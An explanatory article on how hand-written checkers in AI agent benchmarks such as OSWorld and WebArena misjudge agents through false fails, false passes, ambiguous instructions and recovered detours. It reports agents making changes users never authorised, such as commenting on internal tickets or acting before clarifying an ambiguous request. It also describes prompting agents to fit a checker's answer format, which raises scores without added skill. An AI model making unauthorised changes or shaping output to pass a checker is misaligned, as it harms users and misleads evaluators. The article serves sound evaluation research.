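# Why hand-written success checks misjudge AI agents: corner cases, detours and pop-ups

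## How does a hand-written checker decide whether an agent has finished a task?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by acting in software. It clicks, types, runs commands or calls tools until it stops or runs out of steps. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks. A typical task has an instruction in plain language, a prepared starting state and a checker. The starting state might be a web shop with customers and orders, or a desktop with a spreadsheet open. The checker is a short program that decides afterwards whether the attempt passed. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes.

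Most hand-written checkers read the final state of an attempt, together with the agent's answer if the task asked a question. The final state consists of the files, database records, settings and open pages that exist when the attempt ends. These checkers ignore the trajectory, which is the record of how the agent got there. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) writes a web agent's trajectory as the sequence $o_1, (r_1, a_1), o_2, \ldots, o_n$, in which the agent observes a page ($o_1$), gives a reason ($r_1$), acts ($a_1$), observes the resulting page ($o_2$), and so on until the last observation ($o_n$).

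Many earlier benchmarks instead compared the agent's actions with a recorded demonstration. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objected that this assumes a single solution for each task and penalises correct alternatives. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had already made a similar case for checking "functional correctness", meaning whether the result achieves the goal. There are usually several ways to reach a page or fill in a form, and a checker that looks only at the outcome can accept all of them.

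### Matching answers, addresses and page content: WebArena

WebArena runs working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a system for managing a shop's content. Its 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and the form of the checker depends on the task.

When the task is a question, the checker compares the agent's answer with a reference answer that people wrote in advance. Zhou and colleagues use three functions. The strictest, `exact_match`, requires an identical string, so if the question is which customer has the most cancellations, only "Samantha Jones" is accepted. `must_include` accepts any answer that contains the reference; if the task is to find a customer's name and email address, the checker applies it once to each. `fuzzy_match` uses a language model (a 2023 version of GPT-4) to judge whether the two texts mean the same thing,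 so that "2h58min" can match "2 hour 58 minutes" as a walking time. Some of these hand-written checkers therefore include a model judge, but only to compare two short texts.

Other tasks ask the agent to reach a page or change something on a site. For these, the checker runs a locator, which fetches the relevant content through a database query, a call to the site's API or a line of JavaScript on the page. It then applies the same string functions to that content. One task tells the agent to post a question asking whether the user needs a car in New York. The checker finds the address of the latest post, opens the post and extracts its text. The attempt passes if the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC".

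WebArena also includes impossible requests, such as one for a phone number that the shop does not publish. The reference answer for these tasks is "N/A", and the agent passes by reporting that the task cannot be done.

### Fetching and comparing: OSWorld

OSWorld gives the agent a full Ubuntu desktop inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the benchmark can reset to a saved state before each attempt. The desktop's state is spread across document formats, configuration files, browser cookies and open windows, so a checker can't read all of it with one query language. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions for OSWorld's 369 tasks, compared with the five they count in WebArena. For example, to check account settings in the Thunderbird mail program, the benchmark decrypts the stored account data with a reverse-engineering tool.

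Once the agent stops, the checker's parts always run in the same order. First, an optional clean-up step puts the machine into a condition the checker can read. A function called a getter then fetches part of the machine's state, and usually another getter fetches the expected value. Finally, a metric compares the two and returns a score, usually 0 or 1, although the design allows decimals for partial success.

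OSWorld's user guide explains a real task configuration. The agent must turn the web page on screen into a PDF, save it to the desktop under the default filename and set the margins to none.

| Field | Value in this task | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | Start Chrome, connect a debugging port, open a blog post by Lilian Weng | Prepares the starting state |
| `result` | `vm_file`: "LLM Powered Autonomous Agents _ Lil'Log.pdf" on the desktop | Getter that copies the agent's file out of the virtual machine |
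| `expected` | `pdf_from_url`: the same blog post | Getter that makes a reference PDF from the live page |
| `func` | `compare_pdfs` | Metric that compares the two files |
| `possibility_of_env_change` | `medium` | Warns that the blog's owner could edit the post |

The getter looks for the file at one exact path. No field specifies the margins the instruction asks for, so the checker tests them only as far as `compare_pdfs` can detect a difference.

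This task needs no clean-up step because its goal is to save the file. A task that edits an open document may need one, because the getter reads the copy on disk, which lacks any edits the agent left unsaved, even if they are visible on screen. The clean-up step can bring the document's window to the front and press Ctrl+S before the getter runs. The instruction often leaves unclear whether unsaved work counts, and this step makes it count.

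A checker can be very specific to its task. In OSWorld's setup tutorial for annotators, the example task is to remove all highlighted words from a document. The checker first compares the agent's document with a reference document and returns 0 if they differ. It then searches the styled text for a yellow background (`#ffff00`) and returns 1 only if it finds none. This works if all the highlights are yellow, but the checker would miss a green one.

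Task writers can also join several checks with "and" or "or". With "or", they can accept more than one result, but only results they thought of beforehand. For facts that change, such as a researcher's citation count, a getter can look up the current value at grading time. Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes them by declaring failure.

How the agent reached the final state doesn't affect the checker's decision. The research group Epoch AI notes in its review of the benchmark that a model loses nothing by reaching the target through unexpected actions, such as editing a spreadsheet with a Python script without ever using the spreadsheet program.

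The approach is still in use, with finer grading. In June 2026, XLANG Lab announced a successor, OSWorld 2.0, on its *OSWorld* project page. It has 108 much longer tasks, each graded against many weighted checkpoints, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. The leaderboard reports both the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied and the older kind of score, the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes.

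### Querying the records: AndroidWorld and WorkArena

Phone apps and business software tend to keep their data in databases, which makes checking simpler. *AndroidWorld* (2024) reads the phone's files, settings and app databases through the Android Debug Bridge, a standard developer tool. Many apps store their data in SQLite, a small database format, and for these the checker verifies that the right rows were added or removed. It looks at the elements on the screen only where inspecting stored data is impractical. *AndroidWorld* argues that checks on stored data are more durable, because a redesign can move or rename a button without changing the stored record. The checking code is also easy to reuse, because a test for whether a file exists works for both a note-taking app and a media player.

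AndroidWorld draws new names, phone numbers and settings for each run of its 116 tasks, so the expected values have to change too. *MAPLE* (November 2026), a paper on a mobile agent, still uses the benchmark and praises its deterministic signals from system state over judging by language models, which it calls "fragile".

*WorkArena* (2024) tests agents on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT requests, staff records and similar office work. For tasks that create records, the checker queries the database for the entries the agent created and verifies their values. For an order, it looks up the order request and checks its contents. *WorkArena++* (2024), which builds longer tasks on the same platform, describes its checker as a function that returns 0 or 1 and may inspect both the database and the current page. WorkArena also supplies a scripted solution for each task. Running it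 confirms the task is feasible and helps maintainers notice when a ServiceNow update has broken something.

### Why benchmark authors chose such programs

Running a finished checker takes almost no compute, which helps when a benchmark has hundreds of tasks and dozens of agents to grade. The same final state also gets the same verdict each time, unless the checker calls a language model or reads a live website. A database query is unaffected by what the agent says about its own work, so if the agent announces that it has placed an order but the row is missing, the attempt fails. This protection against false claims is weaker when the task is to answer a question, because the checker grades the agent's words. It is absent when the task is impossible, because the checker looks only for a declaration of failure.

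Writing the checker is the time-consuming part. Xie and colleagues estimate that writing and examining it took a graduate student about two hours per task on average. Two authors who had not written a task then attempted it, and the team spent over 400 more hours on four rounds of checks. They still say that more time and more deliberate attempts to break the checkers could reduce both kinds of error, passing failed attempts and failing successful ones.

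### An example: one blue mug

An invented task makes those errors easier to see. The instruction is "order one blue mug to the office address". The shop stores each order as a row in a table, and the office is at 12 Mill Lane. A reasonable author might write:

```python
def check(orders, start):
    new = [o for o in orders if o.placed_at > start]
    if len(new) != 1: return 0
    o = new[0]
    return int(o.item == "Mug (blue)" and o.quantity == 1 and o.address == "12 Mill Lane")
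```

The second line is a getter that fetches the orders placed since the attempt began. The remaining lines are the metric, with the expected values written into them. An agent may find the mug by searching, browsing the kitchen section or reordering from an old receipt, and all three routes pass.

Suppose the agent types the address as "12 Mill Ln". The courier will still deliver the mug, but the checker fails the attempt because the string doesn't match the expected address. Or suppose the shop creates the row as soon as the customer confirms the basket, before payment, and the agent stops there. The checker passes the attempt because the item, quantity and address are correct, even though the mug won't arrive because the agent never paid.

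### The two errors as sets

Let $S$ be the set of outcomes that satisfy the instruction, and $A$ the set of outcomes the checker accepts. A perfect checker would have $A = S$. The abbreviated address is a false fail because it is in $S$ but not in $A$, and the unpaid order is a false pass because it is in $A$ but not in $S$.

Epoch AI found checkers in OSWorld that were stricter than the task instructions and others that were looser. In one task, the agent must find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month. The checker also requires the time to be noon on both dates, which the instruction never mentions. In another, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet shown at 260%. The checker tests only whether the zoom level has fallen, so an unreadable 10% would pass.

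Some of these errors cannot be fixed by changing the metric. Write the getter as $g$, the metric as $m$ and the expected value as $e$, so that the checker accepts an outcome $x$ when $m(g(x), e) = 1$. If the getter returns the same value for two outcomes, $g(x) = g(y)$, both must receive the same verdict. If only one of them satisfies the instruction, that verdict is wrong for one of the two. In the mug task, an agent that places the right order and also deletes the customer's saved addresses leaves the same order row as an agent that only places the order. A stricter comparison will not separate them, so the getter would have to fetch more of the state.

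A task is broken if no agent can reach an outcome in both $S$ and $A$ from the starting state. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an OSWorld task about battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery data.

### Counting the errors

An audit counts actual attempts rather than the possible outcomes in $S$ and $A$. As a made-up example, suppose experts review 200 attempts at tasks like this one and compare their verdicts with the checker's.

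| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt is correct | 60 | 20 (false fails) | 80 |
| Attempt is wrong | 12 (false passes) | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 72 | 128 | 200 |

Recall is the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts, here 60 of 80, or 75%. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts, 12 of 120, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, 60 of 72, or about 83%.

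Precision depends on the agent as well as on the checker. If $p$ is the share of attempts that are correct, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-pass rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

If a weaker agent gets only 20 of 200 attempts right, and recall and the false-pass rate stay the same, the checker accepts 15 correct attempts and 18 wrong ones, so precision drops to about 45%. The weaker agent's reported score is then 16.5% against a true success rate of 10%, while the stronger agent's is 36% against a true 40%. Recall and the false-pass rate can also differ between agents, because a gap between $S$ and $A$ causes errors only when an agent's attempt falls in it.

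Lù and colleagues compared the benchmarks' official checkers with expert reviewers on real web tasks. The checkers had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, or roughly four false fails for every false pass.

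## Why do checkers reject correct results they did not expect?

A checker produces a false fail when its author listed only one or a few correct outcomes and the agent reached a different correct one. The outcomes may differ in the wording of an answer, the contents of a file, or the place where a program stores a setting, or the checker may require a condition missing from the instruction. These cases concern finished work, and attempts in which the agent makes a mistake and then recovers raise further difficulties.

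### Wording

In one WebArena task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. Lù and colleagues describe an attempt in which the agent correctly replied, in a full sentence, that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The attempt failed because the task uses `exact_match`, which accepts only the name by itself. The looser `must_include` would have passed the sentence because it contains the name.

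WebArena uses exact matching less often than it checks whether an answer contains a required string. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on an agent for web, desktop and mobile tasks, counts 45 tasks that use `exact_match` and 176 that use `must_include`. But `must_include` also rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. For example, it rejects "2h58min" when the required string is "2 hour 58 minutes". *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark of tedious web tasks, keeps WebArena's string functions, so it has the same weaknesses.

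Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed GPT-5.5's attempts at a subset of 165 tasks that WebArena's checkers had marked as failures. They overturned a failure if string matching had rejected an answer that was equivalent but in another format, contained harmless extra text, or listed items in a different order when the instruction didn't specify one. They also overturned it if the agent had changed the site correctly and the final string check missed it. They did not overturn failures for half-completed forms or for answers that the agent inferred without evidence from a page. Dong and colleagues found a similar WebArena case, in which an agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts about books but was still marked as failing.

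Some failures are harder to blame on either the agent or the checker. In one run that Gan and colleagues describe, the agent worked out a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It then sent its final actions in an invalid format, and the run ended in an execution error. The agent had the right answer, but following the answer format is arguably part of its job.

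Developers can avoid many of these failures by telling the agent which answer format the checker expects. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information*, which documents tests of the company's computer-using agent, includes a prompt for web tasks that tells the agent to give an answer such as "42" with no introductory phrase, and that answers in another format will earn no reward. This raises the agent's score without making it better at using websites, so it can outscore an equally capable agent whose developer did less to fit the checker.

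### Files that differ but do the same job

For tasks that produce a document or spreadsheet, the checker often compares the agent's file with a reference file. This comparison can detect differences the user would not care about. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which announced a repaired version of OSWorld, gives several examples from the original benchmark.

A checker that compares the text of spreadsheet formulas will reject `=B2+B3+B4` if the reference is `=SUM(B2:B4)`, even though both give the same total for three numbers. Comparing the calculated values would fix this, but it would also accept a total that the agent typed in as a number. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the user expects the total to update.

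Another task asks the agent to set the first two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. A blank line separates them. An agent that selects both paragraphs together also changes the spacing of the blank line, while an agent that selects them one at a time does not. XLANG Lab considers both results correct, but the files differ, so a checker with only one of them as its reference fails the other.

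A third task is to join two CSV files (plain-text tables). The instruction doesn't specify what to do with the header row at the top of each file. An agent might keep one header, since the result is a single table, or keep both, since the instruction is only to join the files. XLANG Lab concluded that the checker should accept every valid way of joining them.

### The same change by another route

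Checking only the final state lets the agent take any valid route, but only if every such route leaves the same data where the getter reads it.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the verdicts of OSWorld-Verified's checkers with those of human reviewers. In one task, the agent had to change Chrome's language to Korean. It did so with shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) rather than through Chrome's settings menu, and the checker failed the attempt. Cui and colleagues attribute the error to a script that allows for only one solution.

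A program can read a setting from several places, such as a preferences file, a launch option or a variable in the operating system. A getter that reads only the preferences file misses a change made elsewhere. In the notation of the previous section, two outcomes $x$ and $y$ both belong to $S$, but $g(x) \neq g(y)$ and the metric accepts only $g(x)$.

Cui and colleagues do not report which commands the agent ran. If a command opened only one window in Korean, the next would still be in the old language, and many users would not call that a change of language. The study's procedure offers some protection against overly generous corrections, because the checker's verdict stood if the two reviewers disagreed about an attempt.

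### Requirements missing from the instruction

In the car-rental task that Epoch AI criticised, the checker requires a time of noon, although the instruction gives only dates. An agent that chooses 10 a.m. has done everything the user asked but fails the check.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, found other OSWorld tasks with unstated requirements. One task asks the agent to use Google Scholar to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to an existing table. The checker compares the new row literally with a reference row, which includes citation figures, the title of a top-cited work and a link to its PDF. The researchers rewrote the instruction to specify the file, the six columns, which figures to use and how to find the PDF link. Success rose from 0% to 100%. The new instruction also made the task easier by giving the address of LeCun's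 profile, so the agent no longer had to do a search that had sometimes ended at a CAPTCHA or login page.

A checker can also contradict the task's instruction. In another task, the agent must give the addresses of five self-service machines in a district of Shenzhen, but the checker requires exactly three pieces of text separated by spaces or line breaks. Five addresses on five lines make at least five pieces, so an agent that gives all five in any ordinary layout fails.

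When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reworded the instruction to ask for three addresses with no title or numbering, the agent went from passing none of three runs to passing all three. The new instruction described what the checker would accept, but the agent was no better at finding addresses.

### Tasks wrongly marked impossible

Agents were supposed to declare some OSWorld tasks impossible. One such task was to customise the background of the VS Code editor in a way that its built-in options did not support, but XLANG Lab reports that agents found an extension that could do it. Other "impossible" tasks could be done with a second application, but the task writer had considered only one.

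An author who marks a task impossible is claiming that no menu, script, extension or other program can do what the instruction asks. A single working method makes that claim wrong, even if it is an extension published after the benchmark's release. If the label is wrong, the checker fails an agent that does the work and passes one that gives up.

Task writers can make the label true by narrowing the request. XLANG Lab added restrictions such as "using only built-in features" to some OSWorld instructions. Under such a restriction, an agent that installs an extension breaks a stated rule, so failing it is fair.

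### Why a longer list of accepted answers is not enough

An obvious fix is to add the rejected result to the list of correct ones. XLANG Lab did this for some tasks and gave full marks to a result that matched any item on the list. This solves the reported case, but the number of correct results grows faster than authors can list them.

An OSWorld task that Cui and colleagues describe shows how this happens. The agent has to identify a photo of Mount Hua, a mountain in China, and rename the file after it. The accepted names included "Hua.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg" and failed. "Shan" is Chinese for mountain, and English speakers use both "Hua" and "Huashan". With two forms of the name and three ways of adding the English word, there are six reasonable filenames:

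| English word added | With "Hua" | With "Huashan" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hua.jpg: accepted | Huashan.jpg: not reported |
| "Mount" before | Mount Hua.jpg: accepted | Mount Huashan.jpg: rejected |
| "Mountain" after | Hua Mountain.jpg: not reported | Huashan Mountain.jpg: accepted |

The list already contained a name with "Mount" and a name with "Huashan". It lacked the combination.

If a task leaves $k$ independent choices open and each has $m$ acceptable options, there are $m^k$ correct results. Suppose an instruction to join two CSV files doesn't specify whether to keep one header or both, which file comes first, or whether the joined file ends with a line break. If both options are acceptable for each choice, there are $2^3 = 8$ correct files. A checker with one reference file accepts only one of them. If the checker's author adds three more reference files, each changing a different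 one of these choices from the original, the checker accepts four. It still rejects the other four, which differ from the original in two or more choices.

Authors usually pick common options, so the share of correct attempts that pass can be higher than the share of correct files on the list. Suppose the agent makes each of $k$ choices independently and picks the author's preferred option 90% of the time. With a single reference file, the checker's recall is then $0.9^k$. Adding the files that differ from the reference in one choice raises recall to $0.9^k + k(0.9^{k-1})(0.1)$.

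| Open choices, two options each | Correct results | Recall with one reference | Results on the longer list | Recall with the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 72.9% | 4 | 97.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 59.0% | 6 | 91.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34.9% | 11 | 73.6% |

Real choices are not independent, and some tasks leave agents almost no choices. But the calculation shows why a list can work well for a short task and badly for a long one, even if agents rarely do anything unusual at each step.

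A better method is to check each choice separately. For the CSV files, the checker could read the rows, set the headers aside and compare the remaining data in either file order. It then needs about $k \times m$ conditions to cover all $m^k$ results. But the author still has to think of every choice. If 10% of correct attempts differ in a way the author overlooked, the checker rejects them, however well it handles the rest. Ignoring differences can also make a checker accept wrong results. If it ignores the order of rows, it will pass a scrambled file even when the user needs the rows in date order.

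### Faulty checkers and ambiguous instructions

When a checker rejects a result, the checker, the instruction or the agent may be at fault. The checker is faulty if the result satisfies every reasonable reading of the instruction. The instruction is ambiguous if the result satisfies one reasonable reading and the checker tests another. The agent failed if the result satisfies no reasonable reading.

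By this test, the checkers for the national park and the rental car are faulty. A checker with a wrong reference answer is also faulty. For example, Epoch AI recalculated the answer to an OSWorld task about prices and got 25.27, while the reference file listed 24.93.

Other cases are ambiguous:

| Instruction | What the agent did | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add a column to a table that has columns A and B | Added it at D | Column C only |
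| "Make Times New Roman the default Font" | Changed the default style in the open document | The default for all new documents |
| Add a note "APP" to a slide | Added a comment | The speaker notes |

Cui and colleagues report the first case and attribute it to an ambiguous task description. Most people would probably use the next free column, but the instruction does not rule out leaving a gap. The other two cases come from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, who found that the agents passed once a simulated user clarified the task.

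Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also class a third task as ambiguous, but here the checker looks faulty. The user asks to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, turned off the system setting that matches that name and controls dimming. The checker reads a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive.

Auditors also have to decide what an ambiguous instruction permits. For the CSV task, XLANG Lab accepts any reasonable reading, while a stricter auditor would accept only the one the user most probably meant. Rejecting the column at D is a false fail under the generous policy but may be correct under the strict one, so two careful auditors can report different error rates for the same attempts.

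### Is guessing what the user meant part of the skill?

People often give assistants vague instructions, and a good assistant can usually work out what they want. Epoch AI therefore considers OSWorld's vague instructions realistic. Its two reviewers noticed that people who knew more about the conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to find an instruction hopelessly ambiguous. This supports the view that an agent should know these conventions too, and that it is fair for a benchmark to mark it down for a strange guess.

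That argument is weaker when knowledgeable people disagree. One OSWorld task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes form a group, so "the first textbox" could also mean the group or only its top box. One of Epoch AI's reviewers thought the task fatally ambiguous, while the other's best guess matched the checker. An agent that guesses differently may still be able to use the presentation program well. Epoch AI therefore treats interpreting instructions and using the software as separate skills, although the score combines them.

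Some instructions ask for advice rather than an action. In one, a user complains that Chrome keeps opening an unwanted website and asks, "What should I do?" An agent that explains the steps has answered the question, but a checker that inspects the computer's settings will find no change.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested how much agents gain from clearer instructions. They gave GPT-5 each OSWorld task and its checker, and told it to add the missing details to the instruction while keeping a natural tone. The researchers then corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand because the new wording had made 20 tasks impossible and five trivial. With the rewritten instructions, average success over three attempts at each task rose from 57.6% to 68.1% for an agent using GPT-5, from 50.8% to 55.5% for Kimi K2.5, and from 70.2% to 73.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

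These gains show that the agents lost points because the instructions left out information that the checkers used. The gains don't measure ambiguity alone, though, because some rewrites worked around faulty checkers, as with the three addresses, and others added helpful facts, such as LeCun's profile page. Claude's smaller gain could mean that it guesses intent better, which would fit the idea that guessing is a skill, but Claude also started with fewer failures and so had less room to improve.

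Outside a benchmark, an agent could ask what the user meant. Standard OSWorld tasks give it nobody to ask, so it has to guess even when checking first would be sensible. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues approximated asking with a simulated user, a model that knew what the checker tested and told the agent what was wrong after each failed attempt. With up to five retries, the GPT-5 agent reached 73.0%, compared with 64.5% when it learned only that it had failed. The researchers suggest that benchmarks should let agents ask for clarification.

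Dong and colleagues propose the stricter rule that a checker should test exactly what the instruction states. If the column must be at C, the instruction should include that requirement. This would make failures easier to interpret, but it would also remove much of the vagueness that agents meet in ordinary use. Benchmark designers who want to test how agents handle both precise and vague instructions could score the two separately, and use vague instructions only where most people who know the software choose the same reading.

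## What happens to the verdict when an agent takes a wrong turn and recovers?

Agents often open the wrong page or choose the wrong item, then notice the mistake and correct it. A detour is a wrong or unnecessary step that the agent can recover from before it finishes. Two agents can each have one blue mug sent to the office and receive different verdicts because only one took a detour. The verdict depends on whether the checker compares the agent's actions with a recording, looks for milestones, or inspects only the final state.

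### Matching recorded actions

*OSWorld* and *WebArena* rejected action matching, but some benchmarks still use it. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes a version for phone apps. Each task has at least one reference trajectory of actions and screenshots. At each step, the model receives the reference history up to that point and proposes an action, which the benchmark compares with the recorded one. The model never operates a live app, so it cannot recover from a wrong turn. The benchmark counts a detour as a wrong answer at that step, then starts the next step from the reference screenshot.

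*A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) warns that step-by-step matching can be unfair, because agents often need to explore. A more lenient method uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of actions that the agent's run and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is search, open, add, confirm, and the agent also reads the delivery page after searching. Step-by-step matching fails from the second action onwards, but the longest common subsequence still contains all four actions.

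This method can pass an agent whose extra actions do harm. An agent that orders a red mug and then the blue one has also performed the whole reference sequence, so it would pass even if it never cancelled the red mug. *AgentSkiller* (2026), a system for generating tool-use tasks, therefore allows extra calls only if they do not damage the state. Applying that rule requires checking the state as well as the actions.

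### Looking for milestones

A milestone is an action or state that every successful attempt must pass through. For the mug, the milestones might be the blue mug in the basket, the office address on the form and the confirmation page. The check ignores whatever the agent does between them. The check's author still has to anticipate the different ways to succeed, because an agent that reorders from an old receipt may never open the basket.

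*AndroidLens* (2025) uses GPT-4o to look for milestones in phone tasks. By default, it divides the trajectory into segments of ten actions. When the milestones have a fixed order, the model looks for one at a time. Once it finds one, it returns the step at which the agent completed it, and the search for the next starts from the following step. The agent therefore isn't penalized for taking a slow or indirect route.

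But the search only moves forward, so it can miss that an agent later undid a milestone. If the agent orders the blue mug, sees the confirmation page and then cancels the order, it has still reached all three milestones, even though the office won't get the mug.

### Four detours on the way to a blue mug

The table shows four attempts that each end with one blue mug on its way to the office. The "order records" checker is the short one from the mug example, which requires exactly one new order with the right item, quantity and address. The "whole database" checker compares everything the shop has stored with a copy made after a direct purchase. The "open page" checker requires the blue mug's confirmation page to be on screen when the agent stops.

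| Detour | Recorded actions, step by step | Milestones | Final state: order records | Final state: whole database | Final state: open page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views an extra page, then orders the blue mug | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass, unless the shop stores page views | Pass |
| Adds a red mug to the basket, removes it, then orders the blue one | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass, if removal deletes the basket record | Pass |
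| Orders a red mug, cancels it, then orders the blue one | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Orders the blue mug, then leaves the confirmation page | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass, unless the shop stores page views | Fail |

The open-page checker fails the last attempt because it treats the confirmation page as the goal. The page is only evidence of an order, and the order still exists after the agent leaves the page. Checking the open page would be right if the user had asked to see a particular page.

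### Clean detours and leftovers

If the agent undoes every change it made on the detour, the final state is the same as after the direct route, so a consistent final-state checker must give both attempts the same verdict. If some change remains, the verdict can differ only if the getter fetches that part of the state.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested harmless detours on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to handle customers' requests. For each of 146 airline and banking tasks, it added a harmless step to the reference solution, such as an extra call that only reads data. The official checker accepted every variant, although the same audit found that it also passed many wrong attempts. The checker can compare the final database, look for expected calls and search the agent's messages for required information, and an extra read affects none of these. But extra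 reads are the easiest detours to judge correctly, so the result is weak evidence of how the checker treats an agent that makes a wrong change and then reverses it.

The cancelled red mug is harder because its order row stays in the database. The mug checker fails any attempt that creates two new orders, a rule its author probably wrote to catch duplicates. If the author relaxed the rule to accept any attempt with a matching blue-mug order, this attempt would pass, but so would one that left the red order active. Ignoring only cancelled orders would be better, though the checker would still miss a cancellation fee stored in a separate payments table.

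*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, uses the broad comparison. It compares the final records with a reference state, whatever steps the agent took. This catches duplicate records, such as a second support ticket for the same problem, and changes to unrelated objects. But a harmless leftover can also count as a difference, unless the benchmark's author has allowed for it.

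*AgentSkiller* instead compares what the agent changed from the starting state with what the reference solution changed. It requires every change the reference solution made and permits additional valid ones. This could accept the cancelled red mug, but only if the task's author counts a cancelled order as a valid change.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Recovery* that some leftovers are hard to see. A screen can look the same after an agent has altered a hidden configuration file. They count a state as recovered only if the same later actions produce the same outcome as from the original state. To test this, they take a desktop attempt that succeeds every time they replay its actions, and stop it partway. A model then leads the agent off course, and the agent tries to return. Finally, the researchers replay the rest of the original actions. The recovery counts if the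 task's checker passes the result and the restored screen matches the original.

This exposes hidden changes that disrupt later work, but it can miss leftover changes that affect neither the remaining actions nor the part of the state the task's checker reads.

### How common are side effects?

In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues asked experts about side effects separately from success. The experts judged whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended effects, such as buying several irrelevant products when the user wanted one. The paper doesn't state how often they answered yes, but its recall figures for model judges all fit 72 cases among the 1,106 test attempts, or about 6.5%. That would be the share of attempts with potentially harmful actions, since the experts did not have to show that any harm followed.

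*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures unauthorised changes more directly. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each task lists the changes the user has authorised. A program checks whether the agent met the goal, then compares every change the agent made with that list. Of 2,211 runs by 11 models, 15.2% included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the goal.

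Ambiguous requests account for much of this second figure. For example, a user asks the agent to forward an email, but two emails fit the description. The agent is supposed to ask which one, so any change it makes before asking is a violation. These tasks also have no goal conditions that the agent could fail. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of runs that met the goal also made an unauthorised change.

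Neither study gives a rate for recovered mistakes. Many of the unauthorised changes were extra work that the agent never tried to reverse, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer. The studies do show that a checker that checks only whether the goal was met will sometimes pass attempts with consequences the user did not ask for.

### When recovery takes too long

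Every extra step also counts against the agent's step limit. If the direct route takes $L$ steps and the limit is $B$, the agent has $B - L$ steps for detours and repairs. An agent that would have finished correctly at step $B + 1$ fails, whatever checker the benchmark uses.

*DetourBench* (2026) measures how close such attempts come to success. Its tasks are small enough for a program to search every route and find the shortest. The benchmark allows an agent 1.5 times as many accesses as the shortest route takes, where an access means opening a record or performing an action. If the shortest route takes 12 accesses, the limit is 18.

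Five models attempted 25 of these tasks three times each. Of the 375 attempts, 99 failed, and 95 of those reached the limit. These 95 ended a median of three accesses from the goal, and 47 were within two. Only 7.6% of their steps were repeated or invalid accesses, so the agents were mostly looking at new material.

The benchmark did not test a higher limit, so it's unclear how many of these agents would have finished. The limit is also tight for an agent that has to explore, because the search for the shortest route starts with the right record already identified, while the agent may have to open a few similar records to find it.

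An agent that reaches the step limit may not have been close to recovering. In a case from the recovery benchmark described next, an agent mistook an idle terminal for one still running a command and waited 96 times until its steps ran out. A higher limit would probably have led only to more waiting. Benchmarks could report failures at the limit separately and, where possible, include how far the agent still had to go, so that readers can tell whether it was recovering slowly or stuck.

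### A benchmark built from failed attempts

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repair their own earlier mistakes. Six agents tried each of 184 long tasks three times in a simulated personal workspace with up to 17 applications. When an agent failed all three attempts at a task, the researchers kept the attempt with the highest partial score, which gave them 619 failed attempts.

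Annotators then found the root cause of each failure, which was the earliest action that the agent did not undo and before which it could still have completed the task. Mistakes the agent had already reversed therefore didn't count. The researchers repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes so that each case contained only one error. They replayed the attempt to that error, or to 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps past it, and handed control back to the same agent. This produced 2,250 starting points.

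Each agent continued three times from each of its starting points, with either no hint, a notice that an earlier step contained an error, or the step, application and type of the error. A model judge then checked the attempt against a list of requirements, and the recovery counted only if every requirement passed. Under its rules, the judge accepts a different route to the required result, so a detour that the agent repairs does not count against the agent. The judge fails a requirement if a later step undid it.

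| Agent | Starting points | Recovery with no hint | Told that an error exists | Told where the error is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
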